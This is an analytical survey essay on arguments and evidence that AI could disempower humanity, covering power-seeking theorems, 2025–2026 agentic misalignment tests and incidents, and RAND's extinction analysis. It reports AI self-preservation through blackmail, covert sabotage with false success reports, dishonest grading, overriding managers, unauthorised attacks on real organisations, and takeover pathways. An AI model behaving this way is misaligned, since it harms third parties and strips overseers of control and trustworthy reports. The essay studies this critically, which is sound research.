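Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

In this formula, *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future. E means the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction keeps the result finite.

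Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent at least as much power under most rearrangements of the rewards. Shutdown offers only one option, to stay shut down. If an agent could end up in any of five states, including shutdown, and five different rewards were shuffled among them, shutdown would get the highest reward in only a fifth of the arrangements. In that sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

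In his 2026 paper, Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue so much power that humanity permanently lost control. Only the third would mean catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues suggest that their agents would take resources at everyone else's expense, but only as a conjecture.

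Thorstad also shows that the theorem's result depends heavily on how a researcher describes shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions would favour going there. If agents behaved that way, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But a clever agent might recognise Dreamland as shutdown under another name, in which case we can't learn much about how clever agents treat shutdown by counting states.

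Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the best reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper. He drops the special assumptions about rewards and considers an agent facing a tree of choices and chance events. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about every result the weaker position allows, and more. With a slightly stronger version of this condition, he proves that an agent would accept some risk to reach the more powerful position, unless it was indifferent between all outcomes. Survival usually meets the condition, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, or do something else.

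Tarsney also proves that this kind of argument is limited, because in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to bring about a few rare successes. The two may choose differently when gaining some abilities means losing others, as it usually does in real choices.

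The limit matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises expected value could not be in a better position, and nearly absolute power (*s* close to 1 in the worked example) would be nearly as attractive. So the theorems give more reason to worry about a system that could probably defeat everyone than about one that would have to gamble. Tarsney is still unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, because training the tendency away may turn out to be easy.

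### Counting possible goals

Developers don't pick a system's goals at random, although assuming that they do is useful in a proof. In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize this weakness in the argument that an AI will probably scheme against its developers because many more possible goals would lead it to scheme than to behave honestly.

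They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. For any set of training examples, vastly more mathematical functions fit those examples and fail on new ones than fit both. If training picked one of these functions at random, the trained network would be useless on anything it hadn't seen. But networks usually do well on new examples, because training strongly favours some functions over others. The number of bad possibilities therefore doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

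Thorstad's version of the objection uses his own character as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing was never likely to produce those values.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that they should have counted the programs or network settings that could produce a behaviour. Far more of these produce simple patterns that work on new examples than complicated patterns that fail. This explains why networks succeed, but scheming might also be simple to produce. By this reasoning, researchers would have to find out which goals training tends to produce, because counting the possible goals would not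 be enough.

Tarsney uses random goals more modestly, to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants. He argues that before developers deploy a capable agent, they shouldn't be extremely confident that they have removed a tendency that most possible goals would give it. Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't refute this argument, but it does refute any attempt to turn a count of goals into a high probability of disaster, including the claim that extinction is likely because few possible goals would allow people to survive. Bales and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks real systems will end up with essentially arbitrary goals needs to give reasons. The shields and the boat race provide some reason, but they also show goals that are clearly connected to the training.

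### Whether AI systems have goals at all

In "I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords", published in *AI and Society*, the philosopher Michael Huemer rejects the first step of the argument by denying that present AI systems have goals. He considers people who misuse these systems the larger danger. A system without goals has no reason to preserve itself or gather resources.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, according to Cappelen and colleagues, that sufficiently sophisticated systems, including current language models, are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If they are right, Huemer's objection fails even for today's chatbots. Their view is controversial, but the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on it. Bales and colleagues stress that the argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or to have humanlike desires. A guided missile has no desires, yet it corrects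 its course to hit its target. The argument depends on whether a system keeps choosing actions that lead to a result and adjusts when people interfere.

Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that systems that behave in this way are very useful for complicated tasks, so people may build them deliberately, or training on those tasks may produce them by accident. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks developers could and should instead provide advanced AI as a range of services, without giving goals in this sense to any system.

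A more theoretical argument is that a sufficiently advanced system must act as if it were maximising something, because otherwise others could exploit its inconsistent choices. Bales and colleagues report that Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales have challenged this argument, partly because avoiding exploitation and maximising expected value are less closely connected than its proponents assume.

Huemer's view is plausible for a model that answers one question and stops, but less so for the agents that companies now deploy on tasks with many steps. Such an agent may have a goal only until its task ends, though, and the worked example suggests that such a brief goal gives it little reason to seek control. The danger grows if developers give agents longer projects and goals that an interruption would set back further.

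Even if Huemer is right about present systems, AI could still be turned against humanity. A person who wants power can use a system that has no ambition of its own to get it. Someone might also deliberately train a system to seek power, and it would then do so even if instrumental convergence were false.

### A moral case for replacing people

Some philosophers find it reassuring that a system that cared about ethics would not be indifferent to people. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose argument Bales and colleagues discuss, hold that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. They argue that such a machine would try to make its goals rational and ethical, so it would not keep an absurd aim like making as many paperclips as possible.

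Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way, despite having general intelligence. An AI might also be very good at planning and persuasion without tending to question its aims.

Even a machine that did question its aims might reach a conclusion that most people would hate. Suppose the resources needed to keep one person alive could support a thousand artificial minds with happier lives. A system that cared only about total happiness would then have a moral reason to replace people, though one that recognised a right not to be killed would reject this. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system could see that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning were far from perfect.

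He may be right about any system that learns morality mainly from people, since few people think replacing humanity would be acceptable. The risk is greater if developers encourage a system to correct human morality where it finds inconsistencies, because our views about population, suffering and the value of future lives contain many. To prevent this, a developer could train the system to accept human correction even when it was convinced that people were wrong, but that would also make it more useful to a tyrant.

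## What tests and incidents show about AI agents harming people to reach a goal

GPT-4o refused when Thorstad suggested giving people tumours, but it had no means of doing so. Since 2025, researchers have given models a goal and some tools and watched what the models did when a person stood in the way. In 2026, agents also attacked real companies that nobody had asked them to attack.

Tests and incidents can support three different claims about an AI agent. It may disregard limits, by doing what its operators forbade or never authorised. It may disregard people's interests, by carrying on when it can tell that someone will suffer. Or it may aim to harm, with suffering as its goal. A driver who speeds along an empty road disregards a limit, one who speeds past a school as children are leaving disregards their interests, and one who steers at a child aims to harm. The argument from indifference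 requires only that an AI disregard people's interests.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, meaning that a model working as an agent chooses a harmful action on its own. In one, a model handling email for an invented organisation had the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the new leaders had other priorities, that a man called Kyle was about to wipe the model, and that Kyle was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he stopped the wipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but that being wiped would permanently end its service to American interests. One experimental version of Claude in that study chose blackmail 65 per cent of the time before the researchers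 tried to correct it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of a post in which Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested would, at least sometimes, harm people to reach a goal. Some engaged in corporate espionage, and in a contrived test some let an executive die. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

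The model disregarded Kyle's interests but had no hostility toward him. It blackmailed him only to stay in operation, as we would expect from the argument from instrumental convergence. A model that lets a man die to reach its goal treats him as expendable, which is the danger behind the claim, although the man here was fictional.

The researchers also wrote the story to rule out the ordinary ways of preventing the wipe. Top management had approved it, a colleague had already argued against it in vain, and the model could do little except send email. This lack of options helps explain why blackmail was common, and it means the results don't measure how often an agent in real use would blackmail its employer. The model could still have let the wipe go ahead, and one that Kutasov and colleagues had retrained did so after considering blackmail and three other options.

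### What reduced the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues now think Claude 4 behaved this way mostly because Anthropic's safety training left a gap. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so Claude hadn't learned how to act on a user's behalf. In an unfamiliar role, it fell back on what it had picked up in pretraining. They also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded the conduct, or whether the rest of the training had generalized badly.

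Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced its average rate of bad behaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with more examples of that kind. Training on ordinary conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

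This counts against the idea that a capable agent will inevitably resort to blackmail when its survival is at stake. Tarsney allowed that developers might easily train such tendencies away, and on these tests they did.

However, the tests may make models look safer than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Opus 4.5. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat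 when training rewards cheating.

### Stories about evil AI

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude mistook the blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI usually does in such stories. They suggest it most likely learned this from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

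In a test that gave Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, it behaved much worse when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the character associated with the name Claude more than the model's idea of how AIs in general behave. The name explains only part of the problem, though, because the rate of bad behavior was still fairly high when the AI was called Claude.

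The researchers also wrote stories in which an AI behaved well and trained models on them before the usual conversational training. The stories didn't mention blackmail, and many described an AI coping calmly with a difficult user, but bad behaviour on the tests still fell. In a larger experiment, they added about 12,000 stories to a collection of documents about Claude's constitution, and the rates fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Together, the stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

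These experiments show that good stories help, but not that bad stories caused the harmful behavior. A direct test would compare two models pretrained identically, except that one never saw fiction about evil AI. Kutasov and colleagues instead added good stories to a model already trained on the bad ones, and they are unsure which feature of the stories helped. Pretraining data also describe many human blackmailers, and the model could have learned from any of them.

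If the hypothesis is right, the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it looks, since a model might resist being wiped only in imitation of fictional machines. Better training data would then be part of the solution. But an agent with a working email account can ruin a real marriage even if it is only imitating a fictional villain.

### Four kinds of failure in summer 2026

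Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in more recent models from six developers. They used an AI auditor to act out invented workplaces, kept the scenarios in which something went badly wrong, and ran most of them 20 times on each model. Because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, the failure rates are a poor guide to which developer's models are safest. They sorted the results into four kinds.

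The first was covert sabotage by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working in a fictional research team. It objected to an experiment that it thought would stop another model from withdrawing its consent to training. After the project leader overruled it, Gemini secretly disabled the experiment, reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Many other models also interfered, but they nearly always told the team. Gemini remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model.

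Some agents also helped with fraud. The founder of a failed startup had paid himself $35,000 and wanted his agent to remove the evidence before the investors saw it. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 19, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's own laptop, after he had told it to stop.

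Models also gave false marks when grading other AIs, a job companies increasingly give them. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI plainly hadn't, because it had refused on ethical grounds to help with surveillance or with causing distress to other AIs. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong mark 85.6 per cent of the time when told that an honest mark would train future models out of such refusals, and 16.7 per cent of the time when told that a dishonest mark would do so. When explicitly allowed to abstain, the Claude models mostly did, but several still sometimes lied.

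In the last case, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company was exaggerating a new model's safety. Managers told it to drop the matter. After failing to reach outsiders itself, it gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her write a public question that would expose the problem. It warned her that she might lose her job, but kept giving her reasons to act. Models seldom leaked information directly, and the highest rate was 3 runs in 20.

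In the sabotage, false marks and whistleblowing cases, the model disregarded limits and overrode people for reasons it considered moral. These are small examples of the danger that a system might act on its own ethical judgments over its operators' instructions. In the fraud case, the model disregarded the investors' interests at a user's request, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control. None of the four cases suggests that the model aimed to harm anyone.

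Lynch and colleagues also mention a real incident that resembles the blackmail experiment. After a maintainer of a volunteer software project rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack to damage his reputation and make him change his mind. It did this even though no researcher had written a script that closed off its other options.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on exercises that required them to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. They reached some of its private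 databases and files.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than steal the answers. Some exercises were impossible because of a design mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got it, so they set out to learn how the program worked.

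Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 said they did so partly to get information about the scoring program or access to it. As far as METR could tell, no such check existed. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One refused to join in, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it manipulation. But METR found that such concerns rarely made much difference. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a human, and only a handful considered doing so.

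The agents were much more considerate towards one another. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances so that the others could learn about the scoring. One hesitated to give up its remaining time, then reasoned that the group would gain more than it would lose by doing so itself.

This is strong evidence that the agents disregarded limits, and fairly strong evidence that they disregarded people's interests, because some named the ethical problem and carried on. It doesn't show that they aimed to harm anyone. One agent could have deleted machines that Hugging Face was using but held back because of the ethical risk, which an agent trying to cause damage would not have done.

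METR's findings about motive are provisional because its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and had no time to check the count of motives in detail. They found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people rather than the scoring program, but could not rule out stronger cases. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the main model was an internal one that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

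### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each run, Claude was told to attack a fictional target and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the tests.

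The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional one, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real and kept going. Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

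Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says that no model pursued a goal of its own. This account is reasonable for the unreleased model. Whether it is reasonable for Mythos 5 depends on how much the model is to blame for a very convenient mistake. The account fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because Anthropic says the models that kept going assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but by its own description Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of its four runs. The other two runs are evidence of disregard for people's interests, while the rest of the incidents mainly show carelessness about limits.

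The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agents sent people malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems. AISI called one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The attempts failed, and AISI wrote in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), that it knows of no real-world harm.

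AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured test can't explain this incident. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the public versions of these models would probably have done less. The agents' actions clearly show disregard for limits. Whether they also show disregard for the people affected depends on whether the agents believed those people were real.

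### Reports from October and November 2026

Later incidents were smaller, and most of the details are secondhand. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions and exploited a flaw in a state website to avoid paying for data. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates the tip to July and reports that the model made it up. Submitting the form and avoiding payment show disregard for limits. The tip could have sent police after an innocent person, so it also shows disregard for people's interests if the agent understood that real officers would read it.

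On 20 October, about 40 AI agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics test FrontierMath. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the company Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to problems that didn't exist and had repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody told them to break in or pose as Epoch AI's staff, but they tried to get at confidential data and some posed as staff. When the experimenters moved them to a copy of the site, some recognised the copy and returned to the original. Trajectory Labs said the model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The order never to give up probably explains much of the agents' disregard for limits.

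OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, training meant to make the agent safer taught it something dangerous. The unused programs are weak evidence that the agent disregarded limits and no evidence that it aimed to harm anyone.

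Nobody has a reliable count of such events, and the reported totals are so far apart that they must be counts of different things. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had internally acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a September Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents across several companies, most of them not known to have hurt anyone.

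### Chasing a score or disregarding people

A sceptic can explain most of the real incidents without supposing that the agents had any attitude to people. The largest ones came from hacking exercises, in which the developers had told the agents to break into something and had then set an impossible task, left them access to the internet or removed the safety filters. OpenAI called its agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly describes what AISI's agents did as "genie behavior", which suggests a wish that comes true in a way nobody wanted.

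Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is far more worried. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test or looking up an answer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with those cases, the attack feels "more than 50%" of the way to an AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. Nobody can measure how close the attack is to a takeover, however, and the jump from fooling a scoring program to wanting control of a company may be much larger than the previous one.

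One reader replied to Cotra that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. That is probably true, but it isn't reassuring, because the argument from indifference is about systems that try very hard to complete a task and give no weight to whoever is in the way. The two readings are largely similar on what the agents were after, but differ on what equally single-minded agents would do with more ability and larger tasks.

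Better evidence would come from watching what agents do when they realise that their actions will harm real people. In the cases so far, Anthropic's unreleased model stopped, Opus 4.7 didn't, and at Hugging Face a few agents held back while hundreds went on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

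The attack also weakens the argument that an agent has little reason to seek control if its goal ends with its task. The agents at Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, but those running out of time handed their notes and unfinished work to others, so the project outlasted many of them.

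## Whether such a system could destroy or subdue humanity, and whether it could be stopped

The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near endangering humanity. Premise 3 is that a system, or the people directing it, would have the means to do harm on a global scale. Premise 4 is that everyone else would fail to stop it. The means needed depend on the harm. Killing every human being would be extraordinarily difficult, killing hundreds of millions would be much easier, and taking power might not require many deaths.

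### Killing everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation didn't count if enough people survived to continue the species.

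This is a sensible way to find out what is possible, because one workable scenario would refute the hypothesis. But it can't show that extinction is impossible, since the team examined only nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a system far more intelligent than its critics would not be limited to those three methods. The objection is partly fair, but as one reader replied, the obvious next step would be to name another method. Nobody can check whether an unknown method would work.

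Nuclear weapons were the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI could launch them all, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, agreed with this conclusion about existing weapons in a panel discussion reported by The Debrief, but added that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it really wanted to.

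Extinction by disease is harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, a plague would have to spare fewer than one person in two million. His team nevertheless concluded that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help to spread it quickly around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the attacker would have to find and kill them too. The team couldn't determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

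Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, but producing that much gas would require an enormous chemical industry with no legitimate customers. The report treats this as a true extinction threat, and so as a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's admission that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing this about.

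An attacker might also combine methods, so that no single method had to be as thorough. A small surviving population could also die out later in a natural disaster that a larger one would have withstood. Both possibilities make it less reassuring that a few thousand survivors would be enough.

In all three scenarios, the RAND team found extinction implausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. This counts against the argument that an indifferent AI would kill people as a side effect of some other project. It counts mainly against a sudden massacre, though, because the team studied attacks on a world that people still run. None of the scenarios covers an indifferent system that has already taken permanent control, which could use up land, water and energy for centuries without ever choosing extinction as a goal.

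### What the system would need

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could exterminate humanity only if it met four conditions:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It can control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching nuclear weapons.
3. It can persuade people to help it and conceal what it is doing for long enough.
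4. It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

They think the attempt would fail if any one of the four conditions were missing. They also think someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The list describes an AI acting by itself. People misusing an AI could supply some of what it lacked. A cult that wanted everyone dead would provide the objective, and a government would provide laboratories, secrecy and the authority to give orders. Misuse would be most dangerous if an AI gave such a cult some of the abilities of a state.

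Neither the experiments nor the incidents of 2026 provide good evidence that any agent has met the first condition. The second and third have become easier to study because researchers can test whether models break into networks or deceive people. The fourth is the furthest from being met.

### Dependence on human industry

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues base an argument against extinction on that last condition. They point out that when one species has wiped out another, it has been by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and they argue that none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI systems with electricity, chips and cables, so the systems aren't competing with them for these things. A superintelligent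 system would presumably understand that it depends on people and want to preserve them, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

After a successful plague, the AI system would stop working before it had reached the survivors, because it depends on people to keep it running. The engineers who run the power stations would be dead or in hiding, and the data centres would switch to backup generators, which run out of fuel unless somebody delivers more. Even with power, processors and disks wear out, and replacing them takes mines, refineries, shipping and some of the most complicated factories ever built. The RAND team expected that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, The Sociable reports.

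For an AI with some ordinary goal, dependence on human labour is a strong reason not to kill people, but only while that dependence lasts. Richards and colleagues accept that if people automated everything from mining to laying internet cables, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were no longer needed. They expect this to take a very long time, because robotics is developing much more slowly than software. Unlike programs, which can be copied almost instantly, every robot has to be manufactured.

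Robots have become a bigger part of the discussion since the essay appeared in 2023. According to a RAND paper, millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. An attacker wouldn't have to build robots if people had already bought them for their own purposes. But a robot that can stack shelves or clean a hospital can't necessarily repair a transformer, let alone run a chip factory. The reply based on robotics requires machines that can maintain all of industry, including themselves. The number of robots in use is a poor guide to how close we are to having such machines.

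An AI might also get help from people. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire workers to do whatever it couldn't. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI might manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation, much as companies train their staff to spot fraudulent emails. Such training would help people detect lies, but an AI that paid for ordinary work might not need to lie much. A technician who replaces a cooling pump for a company he has only dealt with by email has no reason to be suspicious.

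Hired helpers could get an AI through the early stages of an attack and keep it running after it had taken power. They couldn't help with the final stage of extinction because they would be dead by then, so the system would need robots. The possibility of human help therefore answers the dependence argument well for conquest, but hardly at all for extermination.

The argument also assumes that the system aims to keep running. The prospect of the data centres shutting down afterwards would not deter a person who hopes to die along with everyone else, or a machine trained by such a person. Dependence on people would still make it very hard for that attacker to kill everyone.

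### Subduing people without killing them

The Existential Risk Observatory's main complaint is that extinction is the wrong standard, because conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. It gives the example of Rotterdam, which German aircraft bombed in May 1940, killing 1,150 people by its count. The Netherlands then surrendered, although the bombing had killed only about 0.01 per cent of its nine million inhabitants. Even killing 99.99 per cent of a population would not amount to extinction. Once an AI had taken control, it could take as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone.

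The contrast is useful, but the figure for Rotterdam makes conquest look too easy. Germany bombed the city on the fifth day of its invasion, when its army was already in the country. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the invasion. The Dutch government escaped to London and went on fighting from there. For the next five years the occupiers relied on their own troops and on Dutch officials, railwaymen and police. An AI that destroyed a city might frighten a government into surrender, but to rule afterwards it would need something to replace those troops and officials.

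That is a lower requirement than RAND's fourth condition, because an occupier can leave the population to run the power stations. It could also use threats, bribes and propaganda in place of some troops. The claim covers permanent subjugation as well as death, so the low number of deaths needed for conquest supports premise 3 more than any of the extinction scenarios do. That low number doesn't show whether an AI could keep control of the world when people wanted to take it back.

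### What present systems contribute

The best-designed experiment on how much AI helps with a dangerous project is in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. The participants then attempted real laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. On the main measure, finishing the central sequence of tasks, 5.2 per cent of those with the models succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

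Those percentages are four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean the models made success less likely.

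The trial is good evidence that in the summer of 2025 a chatbot could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist. Much of the skill is manual, and written advice can teach only part of it. But the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than the mid-2025 models used in the trial. Hong and colleagues also studied novices. A government laboratory or a cult with trained scientists might get more out of a model's advice, or might need it less.

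Computer networks are a more favourable setting for AI because attacking them requires no physical work. Britain's AISI has built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps in order, from exploring the network to seizing control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The best single attempt by a model released up to February 2026 completed 22 steps. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version of the model had also completed a shorter exercise that earlier models had failed, an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

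The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected target. These results are still much more worrying than those of the laboratory trial, because they concern part of RAND's second condition, control over physical systems, and they improved within months. A system that can get into a power company's computers could cause blackouts and deaths. Keeping the grid down for weeks while engineers disconnected machines and operated switches by hand would be a different and harder task, and no published test involves anything close to it.

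### War without a hostile machine

AI could also contribute to mass death without any system turning against people. Richards and colleagues think that disasters that kill millions of people are more likely to come from flawed AI of limited intelligence than from superintelligence. Their example is a fault in an automated nuclear strike system. Less directly, leaders might rely on bad advice from a machine in a crisis.

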